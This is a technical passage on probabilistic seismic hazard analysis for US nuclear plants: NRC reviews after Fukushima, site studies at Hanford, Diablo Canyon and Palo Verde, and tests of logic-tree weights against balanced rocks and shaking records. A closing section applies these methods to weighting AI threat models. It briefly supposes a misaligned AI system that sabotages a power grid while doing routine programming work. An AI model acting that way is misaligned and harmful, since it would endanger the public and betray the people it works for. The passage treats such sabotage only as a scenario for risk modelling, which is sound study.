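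For the post-Fukushima exercise, the agency waived this step in the central and eastern states and told plants to use the regional source model unchanged. This saved time and made the plants' results comparable, but it also meant that nobody had to look for new faults near the plants.

Each plant's hazard analysis also had to account for the ground beneath the site. Regional equations for the eastern states predict shaking on very hard rock, in which seismic shear waves travel at about 2.8 km per second. Most reactors stand on softer material that changes the shaking. Analysts run rock motions of several strengths through a computer model of the soil layers to calculate how much the layers amplify or reduce each frequency. Because the layers' properties are uncertain, analysts repeat this for at least 60 randomly varied soil columns. They then combine the results with the rock hazard to get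 the hazard at the plant's control point, the depth at which its design spectrum applies.

### Hanford

The letter named four western plants: Columbia in Washington State, Diablo Canyon and San Onofre in California, and Palo Verde in Arizona. San Onofre closed before it had to report. The other three could not use the eastern models and had to carry out Level 3 studies within three years.

Energy Northwest's Columbia plant stands inside the Hanford Site, a 1,518 km² DOE complex with several nuclear facilities. DOE reviews its hazard studies at least every ten years, and its reviewers had already rejected the 1996 Hanford study because new data, models and methods might change the results. Energy Northwest agreed to share the cost of the replacement study (Coppersmith, Bommer and colleagues, 2013, *An Application of the SSHAC Level 3 Process*).

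DOE began planning the study more than two years before the kickoff meeting in April 2012. The first two rounds of workshops took place in July and December 2012, and the schedule put the third in November 2013 and the final report in August 2014. That left only about seven months to analyze the ground under the reactor before the NRC's deadline of March 2015.

Hanford's geology made the source model difficult. Faults have folded thick layers of basalt into long ridges, and geologists still debate whether those faults can produce earthquakes today. According to the NRC's 2021 report *Seismic Hazard Evaluations for U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, the experts identified 20 faults for the model, including the Rattlesnake Mountain and Saddle Mountains faults. They added zones of scattered earthquakes and the Cascadia subduction zone, where the Pacific seafloor slides under the continent. For crustal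 earthquakes, the ground-motion team scaled a backbone model into nine versions whose predictions cover a wider range than those of four published western equations.

NRC staff then checked parts of the model themselves. For the Rattlesnake Mountain fault, they repeated the hazard calculation with 27 of the 189 crustal ground-motion models and closely matched the study's result. The comparison was a good test of the arithmetic but not of the experts' choices, because the staff used much of the same input.

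The staff used separate evidence to test the study's slip rate for the Saddle Mountains fault. Slip on the fault raises the ridge above it, so they calculated the ridge height and shape that the study's rate would produce and compared them with the real ridge. They also tried slip rates 30 to 50 percent higher. If rupture sizes stay the same, a fault that slips twice as fast ruptures twice as often, so an error in the slip rate changes that fault's contribution to the hazard in the same proportion.

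Basalt and softer sediment alternate in the upper 350 meters, which added another problem because waves repeatedly pass between fast and slow layers. The team calculated the hazard at the top of a deeper basalt formation and left the effects of the layers above it to separate analyses for each facility, so the same hazard study could serve all of them.

### Diablo Canyon and Palo Verde

Diablo Canyon and Palo Verde each had their own source model and shared a ground-motion study, which the consulting firm GeoPentech published in 2015. The experts fitted a common mathematical form to published equations and sampled 2,000 new models from the resulting distribution. They placed the models on a Sammon's map, the kind of chart the NGA-East team used to find gaps and clusters. To avoid relying only on the published equations, they also plotted versions of each equation shifted up and down to reflect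 its uncertainty. For Diablo Canyon, they drew a boundary around all these points.

The Hanford ground-motion team worked on the same problem at the same time but scaled a backbone model instead. Both methods passed a Level 3 review, so the SSHAC procedure does not by itself determine what a ground-motion logic tree looks like. No one ran both methods at the same site for the NRC exercise, which would have shown how much the choice matters.

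Palo Verde lies in a quiet part of Arizona, east of California's fast-moving faults. The NRC reports that, for earthquakes within 400 km, the experts included 18 faults and two alternative maps of background zones, one with two zones and one with six. To check the background zones, NRC staff filled them with virtual faults, which are invented fault planes that let the analyst calculate the distance to a long rupture instead of treating a large earthquake as a single point. The staff used 324 virtual faults for one zone at Hanford.

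At Diablo Canyon, the arguments are about specific faults just offshore. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the plant's owner, estimated the slip rate of the largest, the Hosgri fault, from evidence at four places along it. Geologists normally date past earthquakes by digging trenches across a fault, but they cannot do that on the seabed, so they look for buried features that the fault has displaced.

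NRC staff instead estimated the Hosgri fault's slip rate from a small basin next to it. Sideways movement on the Hosgri has pulled open this basin, which is bounded by a second fault. Using sound-wave images of the seabed layers, the staff measured how far the second fault had opened, converted that into movement along the Hosgri, and divided by the ages of four buried surfaces. This gave slip rates over several periods, so they could see whether the Hosgri had sped up or slowed down.

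The smaller Shoreline fault lies closer to land. It crosses old river channels, now buried under the sea, but has moved them by little or no detectable amount. For example, if a channel is 100,000 years old and has shifted by less than 10 meters, the fault slips at less than 0.1 mm per year. A slow fault ruptures rarely, but a rupture close to the plant could shake it hard, which makes the fault's contribution to the mean hazard difficult to calculate. The slow rate keeps that contribution small as long as the channels are as old as assumed and the images are sharp enough to show any movement.

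The staff recalculated the hazard from both faults with three slip rates and many ground-motion models. They also used two methods to check how the ground under the plant changes the shaking. One used earthquake recordings from stations on either side of the turbine building, and the other used measured wave speeds. Few plants have the on-site recordings needed for the first method.

### What the plants found and changed

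World Nuclear News reported in 2014 (*NRC sets seismic priorities*) that 16 of the 60 central and eastern sites needed no further action. The NRC divided the sites that needed more work into three groups by how far the new spectrum exceeded the old one, how strong the shaking was in absolute terms, and what earlier studies had found. The 10 sites in the first group had until June 2017 to finish their risk evaluations, and the 11 in the second had until the end of 2019. At sites in the third group, the new spectrum exceeded the old one by a small amount, and the agency had not decided which of those sites needed a risk evaluation.

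The NRC's *Treatment of Reevaluated Seismic Hazard Information* (2019) reports that 38 of 59 sites nationwide had a new spectrum above the original design between 1 and 10 Hz. Fifteen sites completed a seismic probabilistic risk assessment. Eight came from the first group, five from the second and none from the third, and the other two were Columbia and Diablo Canyon. Four sites in the first two groups (Indian Point, Pilgrim, Oyster Creek and Palisades) shut down without completing one.

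By July 2019 the NRC had decided that 47 sites needed no further regulatory action. Nine sites still had a risk assessment under review or in preparation, and three had theirs postponed because of planned closures. The agency slightly missed its original target of collecting the necessary information from every plant within seven years of the letter.

In March 2014, EPRI told the NRC that the new hazard estimates did not raise the calculated seismic risk of the US fleet as a whole. NRC staff confirmed that the estimates were consistent with their 2010 review. Risk at individual plants can change greatly even when the fleet total does not, and the 2010 review had found increases at some.

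Some plants strengthened equipment or planned to. Others rewrote procedures for relay chatter, in which shaking makes electrical contacts open and close and can trip or start machinery. Two plants told the NRC that operators would have to take specific steps to deal with chatter. At all 38 sites where the new hazard estimate exceeded the design spectrum, a check found that an earthquake at the new level would not drain the spent fuel pools.

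Critics object that much of this was voluntary. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reports in *Earthquakes and the H.B. Robinson Plant* that earthquake risk alone exceeds the NRC's safety goals at Robinson, a South Carolina plant. One of these goals is that a large, early release of radioactivity should happen no more than once in 100,000 years. The group warns that the turbine building could collapse and disable critical backup cooling systems. Duke, the plant's owner, agreed to upgrade only the emergency backup systems that the NRC had required after Fukushima.

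The agency replies that its safety goals are targets, not legal limits, and that it orders changes at existing plants only if a case-by-case review justifies them. In January 2019 its commissioners rejected draft rule provisions that would have required every plant's emergency strategies to account for the new seismic hazard. They judged that adequate protection did not require such a general rule and left the question to plant-by-plant reviews.

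The NRC's own records support part of the criticism. The staff counted changes that plants had only planned in deciding that no further action was necessary, and some owners had described their changes without making them formal commitments. Most plants never reported finishing the improvements they proposed in the 1990s, which is a reason to check that the newer changes were carried out. But the NRC learned from the exercise which buildings and parts matter most at the 15 sites with full assessments. It did not know this in 2010.

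### Later models of ground motion and soil

The NRC did not want to repeat the whole exercise each time a new model appeared. In December 2019 it presented a plan to update the central and eastern hazard estimates itself, using NGA-East and newer methods for soil. The NRC's *Seismic Activities Related to the Process for the Ongoing Assessment* gives the steps:

1. The staff calculate a new spectrum and compare it with the original design at 1, 2.5, 5 and 10 Hz. If it is lower, no further check is needed.
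2. If it is higher, they compare it with the plant's post-Fukushima spectrum. An increase of up to 10 percent needs no further check.
3. If the increase is larger, they estimate how much the frequency of core damage has changed, averaged over calculations at four frequencies.
4. If the average increase is at least 1 in 100,000 per year, they carry out a more detailed risk analysis.

In the six-branch example, where the hazard curve has a slope of 2.5, a 10 percent increase in shaking makes the site exceed a given level 27 percent more often. A plant could therefore pass the second step with a noticeably higher hazard. But comparing each update with the fixed post-Fukushima spectrum stops a series of small increases from going unnoticed.

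By September 2025 the staff had issued 13 site reports. The NRC found that no further evaluation was warranted at Vogtle, where this method produced the hazard curve quoted at the start of the first section. The update leaves out Columbia, Diablo Canyon and Palo Verde because NGA-East does not cover the western states.

The new soil methods came from the study by Rodriguez-Marek and colleagues, who used a Level 2 process for site response. American studies had often handled site response outside the SSHAC procedure, although the Swiss had given it a separate expert panel in PEGASOS. Rodriguez-Marek's team built logic trees for wave speed, damping and the behavior of soil under strong shaking at two sites, Garner Valley in California and Savannah River. The uncertainty in some of these elements was at least as large as that in the source and ground-motion models.

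A soil node could therefore change a hazard result considerably. If the six-branch site had a lognormal soil factor with a median of 1 and as much uncertainty as its ground-motion models, the mean hazard would rise from 2.37 × 10⁻⁴ to about 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ per year, and the 1-in-10,000 shaking would rise from 0.42 g to about 0.52 g.

Analysts had usually covered soil uncertainty by running a best-estimate profile, a stiffer one and a softer one. Rodriguez-Marek and colleagues show that the three sets of results can cross at certain frequencies, where the uncertainty seems to vanish. This is the same pinching problem that occurs with ground-motion equations. To address it, they built a full logic tree, reduced it to five representative branches at each frequency, and compared the spread with a minimum value.

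### Cost, sponsors and the supply of experts

In its 2012 letter, the NRC estimated that an average plant would spend 1,700 hours on the seismic hazard evaluation and 3,500 on the risk assessment. The first figure is too low for the western plants. A Level 3 study needs at least three workshops, and if only 25 people attended each one for three eight-hour days, the workshops alone would take 1,800 hours. Sharing studies reduces the work per plant. The eastern source model served about 60 sites, DOE and Energy Northwest split the Hanford study, and Diablo Canyon and Palo Verde used the same ground-motion work.

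Sharing models also concentrates influence in a few organizations. Utilities fund EPRI, which wrote the screening guidance, updated the eastern ground-motion model and calculated that the fleet's risk had not risen. The NRC helped to sponsor the eastern source model and later accepted hazard studies that used it. The SSHAC process addresses this by giving the technical teams ownership of the judgments in a report, even though the sponsors own the report itself. For the Hanford study, Coppersmith and colleagues assign responsibility for those judgments exclusively to the technical experts and their leaders.

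The NRC checked the industry's numbers. In 2014 it kept at least eight sites on the list for further work, in some cases because its own calculation gave a different spectrum from the owner's. But by March 2023 it had received only two outside comments on its plan for updating the hazard estimates, so few people outside the industry and the agency are checking the work.

At a 2014 briefing for the NRC commissioners, Greg Hardy, an engineer at the consulting firm Simpson Gumpertz & Heger, said the main challenges included the tight schedule, limited expertise in both industry and the NRC, and the tension between changing science and stable regulation (Hardy (2014), in *Japan Near-Term Task Force Recommendation 2.1 for Seismic Hazard Evaluations*). The 10 percent allowance in the later screening addresses that tension.

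The same few people appear throughout this work. All six people who wrote the NRC's 2018 guide also worked on the studies or reviews in this section. Ake, Munson, Stamatakos and Juckett wrote the agency's 2021 account of the plants' hazards. Ake and Munson also helped build the soil logic trees in a project that Juckett managed. Coppersmith and Bommer co-wrote the account of the Hanford study. This overlap adds to the risk that a shared mistake goes unnoticed. Recalculating the hazard curves would not reveal such a mistake, but measurements such as the height of the Saddle Mountains ridge might.

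## Testing weighted models against observations

A seismometer at the plant seems to offer the simplest check on a hazard study, because the shaking there either passes a given level or does not. Suppose the site in the six-branch example has gone 60 years without shaking above 0.3 g. If the branch weights are probabilities, Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

$$W_i' = \frac{W_i\,e^{-\lambda_i T}}{\sum_k W_k\,e^{-\lambda_k T}}$$

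Here *T* is the number of quiet years, and e^(−λ_i T) is the probability of *T* quiet years if end branch *i* is right. Even for the branch with the highest hazard, 8 × 10⁻⁴ per year, that probability is 95 percent. The branch's weight therefore falls only from 0.12 to 0.116, and the mean hazard from 2.37 to 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ per year. Observations over a plant's whole licensed life could therefore provide little evidence about its logic tree.

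### A rock that has not fallen

Some geological evidence covers far longer periods. A precariously balanced rock, for example, is a boulder on a narrow base that strong shaking would topple. If one at the site would fall at 0.3 g and has stood in its present shape for 10,000 years, shaking there has probably not reached 0.3 g in that time.

| End branch | Frequency of exceeding 0.3 g (10⁻⁴ per year) | Original weight | Weight after 60 quiet years | Chance that the rock stands for 10,000 years | Weight given the rock |
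|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, G1 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.182 | 74% | 0.427 |
| S2, G1 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.121 | 55% | 0.211 |
| S1, G2 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.242 | 37% | 0.283 |
| S2, G2 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.160 | 14% | 0.069 |
| S1, G3 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.178 | 2% | 0.011 |
| S2, G3 | 8 | 0.12 | 0.116 | 0.03% | 0.0001 |
| Mean hazard (10⁻⁴ per year) | | 2.37 | 2.33 | | 0.72 |

The rock lowers the mean by 70 percent. The median falls from 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.6 × 10⁻⁴, and the 85th percentile falls from 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁴.

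This result depends on the rock's age and strength. The mean is about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ if the rock took its present shape only 5,000 years ago, or if it needs 0.4 g to fall and the hazard curves have a slope of 2.5. If there is a 10 percent chance that the geologists have misread the rock completely, so that its survival is no evidence, the mean is 1.15 × 10⁻⁴. The calculation also assumes that earthquakes have been about as frequent over the past 10,000 years as they will be during the plant's life.

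Using Bayes' rule also assumes that one of the branches is right. A team that regards its weights as grades of merit has no probabilities to update. If every branch is wrong, the rule will still shift weight toward the branches that make the rock's survival most likely.

### Balanced rocks near Diablo Canyon

Rood, Rood and colleagues (2020), in *Earthquake Hazard Uncertainties Improved Using Precariously Balanced Rocks*, applied this kind of evidence to a real logic tree. They worked at Double Rock, a pair of former sea stacks on the central California coast, about 6 km from the Hosgri fault. The Diablo Canyon plant is at a similar distance from the fault and has similar ground conditions.

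Researchers photographed seven balanced rocks from all available angles, built three-dimensional models, and calculated each rock's chance of toppling at different levels of shaking. The calculation used peak ground velocity as well as peak ground acceleration, because a longer push gives a rock more time to tip over. The most fragile rock had a 50% chance of toppling at 0.45 g.

Rood and colleagues dated the rocks by measuring beryllium-10, which cosmic rays produce in exposed stone. Each balanced rock became fragile when neighboring blocks fell away, so the age of the newly exposed surfaces shows when that happened. The 31 samples gave ages from 17,000 to 95,000 years. The team took the youngest cluster, six samples averaging 21,000 years, as the age of all seven rocks in their present form.

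They then checked the end branches of the plant's 2015 hazard study, which they had updated with a newer ground-motion model. They set a branch's weight to zero if it gave the most fragile rock less than a 5 percent chance of surviving 21,000 years, which is equivalent to the rock toppling more than about once every 7,000 years on average. They rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1.

| Peak acceleration at 1 in 10,000 per year | Before | After | Change |
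|---|---|---|---|
| From the mean hazard curve | 1.02 g | 0.74 g | −27% |
| 5th percentile | 0.47 g | 0.44 g | −6% |
| 95th percentile | 1.51 g | 0.97 g | −36% |
| Width of the 5th–95th range | 1.04 g | 0.53 g | −49% |

The reduction in mean shaking is uncertain. It ranged from 8 to 51 percent when Rood and colleagues varied the rock's strength and age within the 90 percent ranges for each. Most of that spread came from the strength, which they could estimate only roughly.

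The 5 percent cutoff is also cruder than Bayes' rule. In the six-branch example, it would remove both G3 branches and leave the relative weights of the others unchanged, giving a mean of 0.98 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 0.72 × 10⁻⁴. It would not penalize a branch that gives the rock a 6 percent chance of staying upright, but would remove one that gives it a 4 percent chance.

Rood and colleagues left Bayesian updating to later work, partly because it makes the weights at one node depend on the branch taken at another, even where experts had weighted the nodes separately. In the example, G1 had a weight of 0.3 under either source model. The update raises it to 0.59 under S1 and 0.75 under S2. These weights are correct, but the ground-motion team never judged that G1's weight should depend on the source model. Rood and colleagues recommend that experts inspect the branches that lose weight and ask whether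 the tree needs new models.

Two of their figures are hard to reconcile. They estimate that the most fragile rock is inconsistent with 93 percent of the weighted hazard curves, assuming that the curves do not cross. If that were exactly right, only the lowest 7 percent would remain, and the new 95th percentile would be close to the old 7th, or about 0.5 g, but they report 0.97 g. Either the curves cross a great deal or the final step removed much less than 93 percent of the weight.

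Standing rocks can only lower a hazard estimate, as Rood and colleagues acknowledge. A rock that fell in an earthquake would be evidence for the higher branches, but geologists look for rocks that are still standing. A program that visits only sites with standing rocks will tend to find that hazard models are too high, even if the models are right on average. No sampled block has fallen in the past 17,000 years, which could mean either that no strong earthquake has struck or that a drier climate has slowed erosion. Three of the eleven authors worked for Pacific Gas and Electric, which owns the plant and benefits from a lower estimate.

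Anna Rood and others later dated balanced rocks at Lovejoy Buttes, near the San Andreas fault, and again found a lower hazard than the existing model estimated, according to Imperial College London's *‘Rock recorders’ reveal drastic drop in earthquake hazard forecasts for LA*.

### Testing the whole distribution

A rock lets analysts choose among the branches of a tree. A different kind of test asks whether the whole tree could be wrong. Marzocchi and Jordan proposed one in 2014, and Marzocchi, Selva and Jordan (2021), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Volcanic Hazard and Eruption Forecasting*, explain it using volcanic ash. For earthquakes, it works as follows:

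1. The analyst chooses a set of observations to treat as interchangeable, such as whether shaking passes a given level at a site in each year. The long-run frequency of exceedance in that set is the unknown quantity.
2. The analyst fits a continuous distribution to the weighted branches, as in ensemble modeling.
3. The hypothesis under test is that the true frequency is a random draw from this distribution.
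4. The analyst counts the exceedances and rejects the hypothesis if the count would be very unlikely under it.

Marzocchi and Jordan call a rejection an ontological error, meaning that the truth lies outside what the experts considered possible. Changing the weights cannot fix this.

Marzocchi and colleagues warn that testing only the mean can reject reliable models, so the test uses the whole distribution. Suppose that the 100 plants, which share one unknown hazard curve, record eight exceedances of 0.3 g in 10,000 site-years. A test of the mean alone would reject the study, because the mean gives that many exceedances a chance of only 0.3 percent. The six branches together give 7.5 percent, because one of them predicts eight. Fifteen exceedances would be a real failure of the study, because the six branches together give that many a chance of only about 0.2 percent.

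A team can make its logic tree harder to reject by widening the range of frequencies it allows. A tree that allowed any frequency from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² per year would pass almost any test but be useless for design. Passing a test therefore means more when the range is narrow.

In the lecture slides *Some thoughts on the testing of seismic hazard models*, Marzocchi (2023) notes that people who regard all probability as belief see little point in testing one model against data, because they already think every model is wrong. They prefer to compare models with one another.

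The data used to test hazard models usually come from the past, and the modelers have often used them already. In *Some thoughts on the testing phase of seismic hazard models*, Marzocchi (2024) therefore distinguishes consistency, which is agreement with data the modelers had, from validation, which requires independent data. A model can pass a consistency test because its builders fitted it too closely to the record. National hazard models forecast 50 years ahead, so few will undergo validation while still in use.

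### Hazard maps and recorded shaking

One site provides too little data to test a hazard map, so analysts pool data from many sites. If a map shows the shaking with a 500-year return period, about 10 percent of sites should exceed it within 50 years. In *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations*, Vanneste, Stein and colleagues (2018) simulated 10,000 shaking histories for an area of about 70,000 km² to see how closely real histories would follow this rule if the map were perfect.

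In simulations of a region as quiet as northwest Europe, shaking exceeded the mapped level at an average of 10 percent of sites over 50 years. Individual simulated histories ranged from almost none to 90 percent, because one large earthquake can push shaking above the mapped level across much of a quiet region. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, 50 years of data would not be enough to detect a map that was 93 percent too low or more than 200 percent too high. In a region 100 times as active, similar to California, the undetectable errors ranged from about 20 percent too low to 30 percent too high. These limits are optimistic because the simulation left out the very largest earthquakes.

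*Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations* compares Italy's 2004 hazard model, its 2019 successor and the 2020 European model with records from 143 stations over about 50 years. With some exceptions, the three models performed comparably, although their maps look different. All three predicted too many exceedances at the shortest return period but were compatible with the records at longer ones.

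Models pass this test more easily at longer return periods because there are fewer exceedances to check them against. Even if every station had run for all 50 years, the network would have collected only 7,150 site-years. That is enough to expect about 15 exceedances of the 475-year shaking, but fewer than one of the 10,000-year shaking that nuclear engineers use.

Marzocchi's slides compare the two Italian national models using about 30 years of records from stations at least 30 km apart. Both models gave the same probability to the observed number of exceedances of the 475-year peak acceleration on rock. At the 50-year level, the newer model gave the observed number 65 times the probability that the older one did, and 1,429 times for rapid shaking. Tests at short return periods can therefore distinguish models that tests at longer ones cannot. But a model that predicts frequent shaking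 well may still be wrong about rare shaking, which comes from larger earthquakes.

Written records of earthquakes go back centuries, but they describe what people felt and what fell down, which historians convert into grades of intensity. Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues (2024), in *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?*, found that recent models for California, Japan, Italy, Nepal and France all predicted stronger shaking than the historical record contains. Their simulations showed that a correct model should be too high as often as too low. If the models were correct and the five comparisons independent, the chance of all five being too high would be 1 in 32.

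Salditch and Stein (2021), in *Do PSHA maps overpredict or are there shaking deficits*, had listed three possible reasons for overprediction. The historical intensities could be too low, the period could have been unusually quiet, or the models could be too high. The 2024 study attributed much of the overprediction to a fourth cause, the equations that convert a model's peak acceleration or velocity into intensity. Stein concluded that the maps have no fundamental problem, though some may be too high and others too low (Northwestern University's *Do earthquake hazard maps predict higher shaking than actually occurred* (2024)). The finding is reassuring about the models but makes the historical record a weaker test of them, because a conversion error large enough to explain the overprediction could also hide a real error in a model.

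Analysts can get more data by testing the source model on its own, since earthquakes are more common than strong shaking at a given site. The Italian team checked the 11 earthquake-rate models behind its 2019 study against 91 earthquakes of about magnitude 5.6 and above since 1787. Nationally, none of the models clearly disagreed with the record, but one fitted very badly in both the northern Apennines and Calabria, with a p-value of 0.0009 in each. Marzocchi cautions that no such test can be very powerful with so few earthquakes.

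California has provided a rare test of forecasts against earthquakes that happened after the forecasts were made. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* reports on 27 models that produced next-day forecasts between 2007 and 2018, a period with 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. About 95 percent of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes and 95 percent with their magnitudes, but only two-thirds were consistent with their locations. Most earthquakes in such tests are small, as *Handling Uncertainty in Models of Seismic and Postseismic Hazards* points out, and seismologists disagree about whether the largest earthquakes behave like small ones.

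### Scoring ground-motion models

Ground-motion models are easier to test than hazard curves because every recording is a data point. The SHARE project scored its candidates with the average negative log-likelihood, in which a lower score is better. For a model with scatter σ, the score is

$$LLH = \log_2\!\left(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\right) + \frac{MSE}{2\sigma^2 \ln 2}$$

where *MSE* is the average squared difference between the logarithms of the recorded and predicted shaking. Raising σ makes the first term worse and the second better, and the score is best when σ² equals *MSE*. A model therefore cannot win by exaggerating its scatter.

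The size of a score also indicates how well a model fits. In *On the Testing of Ground-Motion Prediction Equations against Small-Magnitude Data*, Beauval, Tasan and colleagues (2012) scored artificial data and found that a perfect model gets about 1.4 to 1.5, while a model whose median is off by one standard deviation gets about 2.0. They then tested published equations on 191 French recordings of earthquakes between magnitude 3.8 and 4.5, and the best ones scored between about 2.5 and 3.5. Weights calculated from those scores would sum to 1 and look reasonable, even though every model tested fits poorly.

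A small difference between two scores may also be due to chance, because recordings of the same earthquake tend to deviate from a model's predictions in the same direction. Suppose 200 recordings come from four earthquakes, with a scatter of 0.35 between earthquakes and 0.5 within each, in natural log units. Treating the recordings as independent gives an uncertainty of about 4 percent in their average, but the true figure is about 18 percent.

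Mak and colleagues propose scoring all the recordings together, with a formula that includes their correlations, and measuring the uncertainty in the score with a cluster bootstrap. In each round, the bootstrap draws earthquakes at random from the data set, allowing repeats and keeping all the recordings of each earthquake together, and scores the models again. After many rounds, the analyst counts how often each model beats each of the others. If model A beats model B in 52 percent of the rounds, the data do not really distinguish them, but at 99 percent they probably do. Mak and colleagues summarize these comparisons in a "distinctness index" and use the same rounds to derive logic-tree weights, which they call frequency weights.

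If a model's weight is the share of rounds in which it performs best, the weights pass the copy test, because an exact duplicate ties with the original and the two split their wins. But under this definition, as under Musson's, some model is always best, even if all of them are bad.

A more serious limit of data-driven weights is that they may not suit the larger earthquakes that matter most. When Beauval and colleagues repeated their test on Japanese earthquakes of magnitude 5 to 7, the ranking of the models partly changed. Some models predicted the shaking from small earthquakes well, but their predictions rose too quickly or too slowly with magnitude. In a quiet country, nearly all the local recordings are of small earthquakes, so the more closely an analyst fits the weights to local data, the more they reflect how well each model predicts shaking from earthquakes that do little damage.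 The bootstrap cannot reveal this problem because it only resamples the recorded earthquakes.

### Later studies and earlier ranges

When there are too few observations to test a hazard study, analysts sometimes compare it with later studies. The study's 5th to 95th percentile range should contain the correct value about 90 percent of the time, so later results should rarely fall outside it.

The Swiss regulator's hybrid result was well inside the refinement project's range at the site Renault examined, and the new mean at Double Rock was inside the original range. For New York City, the 2018 mean was near the edge of the 2023 range, but this compares the old mean with the new range rather than the new mean with the old range. Petersen and colleagues describe the changes in the 2023 US model as substantial, with both increases and decreases.

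Staying inside an earlier range is a weak test, partly because some results are almost certain to do so. The Double Rock result used the same branches with new weights, and at any level of shaking a weighted average must lie within the range of the branches it averages. Likewise, if research settled the ground-motion node in the six-branch example, every possible new mean would lie between the lowest and highest branches, even if the true hazard did not. The Swiss comparison is better evidence because the hybrid had a different source model, but both used the same Swiss earthquake data and ground-motion models.

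A later result outside the earlier range is much more informative than one inside it, because it shows that the first tree left something out. The El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake revealed such an omission in UCERF2, which used only one value for the maximum magnitude of background earthquakes. The earthquake exceeded it.

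## What seismic practice suggests for weighting rival AI threat models

Researchers who study severe harm from artificial intelligence (AI) also have to weigh rival models that no one can show to be right. These are called threat models, and each describes how an AI system could lead to a specified severe harm. In one, a criminal gang uses an AI system to find a flaw in a hospital's software, break in and lock its computers. In another, a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, sabotages a power grid while doing routine programming work. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, reserve the term for harm that an adversary intends, but other researchers use it for both kinds of case.

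AI risk modelers have borrowed event trees, fault trees and expert elicitation from the nuclear industry. They do not appear to have used the SSHAC process or weighted rival threat models as branches of a logic tree. The parallels with seismic practice are therefore inferences, and some do not hold.

### How modelers put numbers on a threat model

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at the research group SaferAI estimate the yearly damage from one kind of cyberattack by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied this method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. They began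 with attackers who get no useful help from AI, then estimated how much an AI system would change each quantity. They used the hardest task the system could solve in two benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) as a measure of its ability.

For ransomware attacks on small businesses, the team asked human experts for the estimates. It approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine accepted. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them, for up to 50 combinations of quantity and AI ability. They then discussed their answers online, in a session run by superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events), and revised them. A computer repeatedly picked one expert at random, drew a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. Each expert was equally likely to be picked,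 so the nine had equal weights, as experts usually do in a Level 4 study.

The experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers and sums of money than about chances of success, which cannot exceed 1. In the combined distribution, the mean risk was above the 75th percentile. If the distribution was lognormal, its 95th percentile was at least nine times its median, so a minority of high estimates accounted for much of the mean, as G3 does in the six-branch example. The experts also judged their own uncertainty unevenly, differing in how consistently they gave wider ranges for estimates further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

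The team also had a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, play five cybersecurity experts. For the ransomware attack, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but some of their other estimates were up to 70 percent lower. The humans' estimate of how much AI multiplied the total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

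For two of the nine attacks, the LLM's answers implied that access to the best AI systems of late 2025 would lower the risk. This was partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers, and partly because they sometimes gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the team had used for attackers without AI. Narrowing a skewed range lowers its mean, so part of the apparent effect of AI came from a change in stated uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

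*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of harm in less detail. Assessors work through a list of an AI system's abilities, knowledge and connections to the world, and write scenarios for how each could cause harm. They place each scenario in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands. The likelihood bands run from more than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion. If team members disagree, they compare their reasons and keep the highest estimate that still seems justified after the discussion.

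*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected judgments from a much larger group of 272 experts from 37 countries, who estimated how severe the harm from 24 AI risks would be over five years under two scenarios. Participants rated only the risks they knew about. This keeps out uninformed guesses, but it also means that different people rated different risks, so a difference between two risks' ratings may partly reflect who rated them.

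### Adding pathways and weighting accounts

Separate pathways to harm are like separate earthquake sources. Suppose that, over some period, an AI-assisted cyberattack has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster and a misaligned system has a 2 percent chance. Either or both could happen, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 3 percent. Suppose instead that two research groups estimate the risk from the misaligned system alone, one at 1 percent and the other at 2 percent. At most one estimate is right, and if they deserve equal weight, the combined estimate is 1.5 percent.

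Using the wrong rule would halve the risk from the two pathways or double the risk from the single one. The error grows with the number of pathways. If ten independent pathways each have a 2 percent chance of disaster, averaging the chances gives 2 percent, but the chance of at least one disaster is 18 percent.

SaferAI's method uses both rules. If an attacker has several independent ways to succeed, with chances *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance that at least one works is

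$$P = 1 - \prod_k (1 - p_k)$$

which gives 2.98 percent for pathways at 1 and 2 percent. The experts' rival estimates of each chance are averaged. The method also has a rule for an attacker who can try only one of several routes. That is a chance branch of the kind found in event trees, because different attackers may choose differently.

It can be hard to tell whether two AI threat models are pathways or rival accounts. A useful test is whether both could be true together. For example, one researcher might say that AI will mostly help amateur hackers and another that it will mostly help professionals. Both groups could become more dangerous at once, even though the claims sound like rivals, and the added risks would then add up. In SaferAI's models, there was no consistent pattern of AI helping weaker or stronger attackers more.

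The rule used by Wisakanto and colleagues treats rival accounts and separate pathways the same way. Their report card shows the highest risk level found in each part of the assessment. With rival accounts, this means the most worried assessor alone determines the result. With pathways, the rule understates the risk instead. Twenty independent pathways at 1 percent each give an 18 percent chance of at least one disaster, but the highest single entry is still 1 percent. Their tool also produces a table that counts the scenarios in each band, so a reader who checks it can see that there are twenty.

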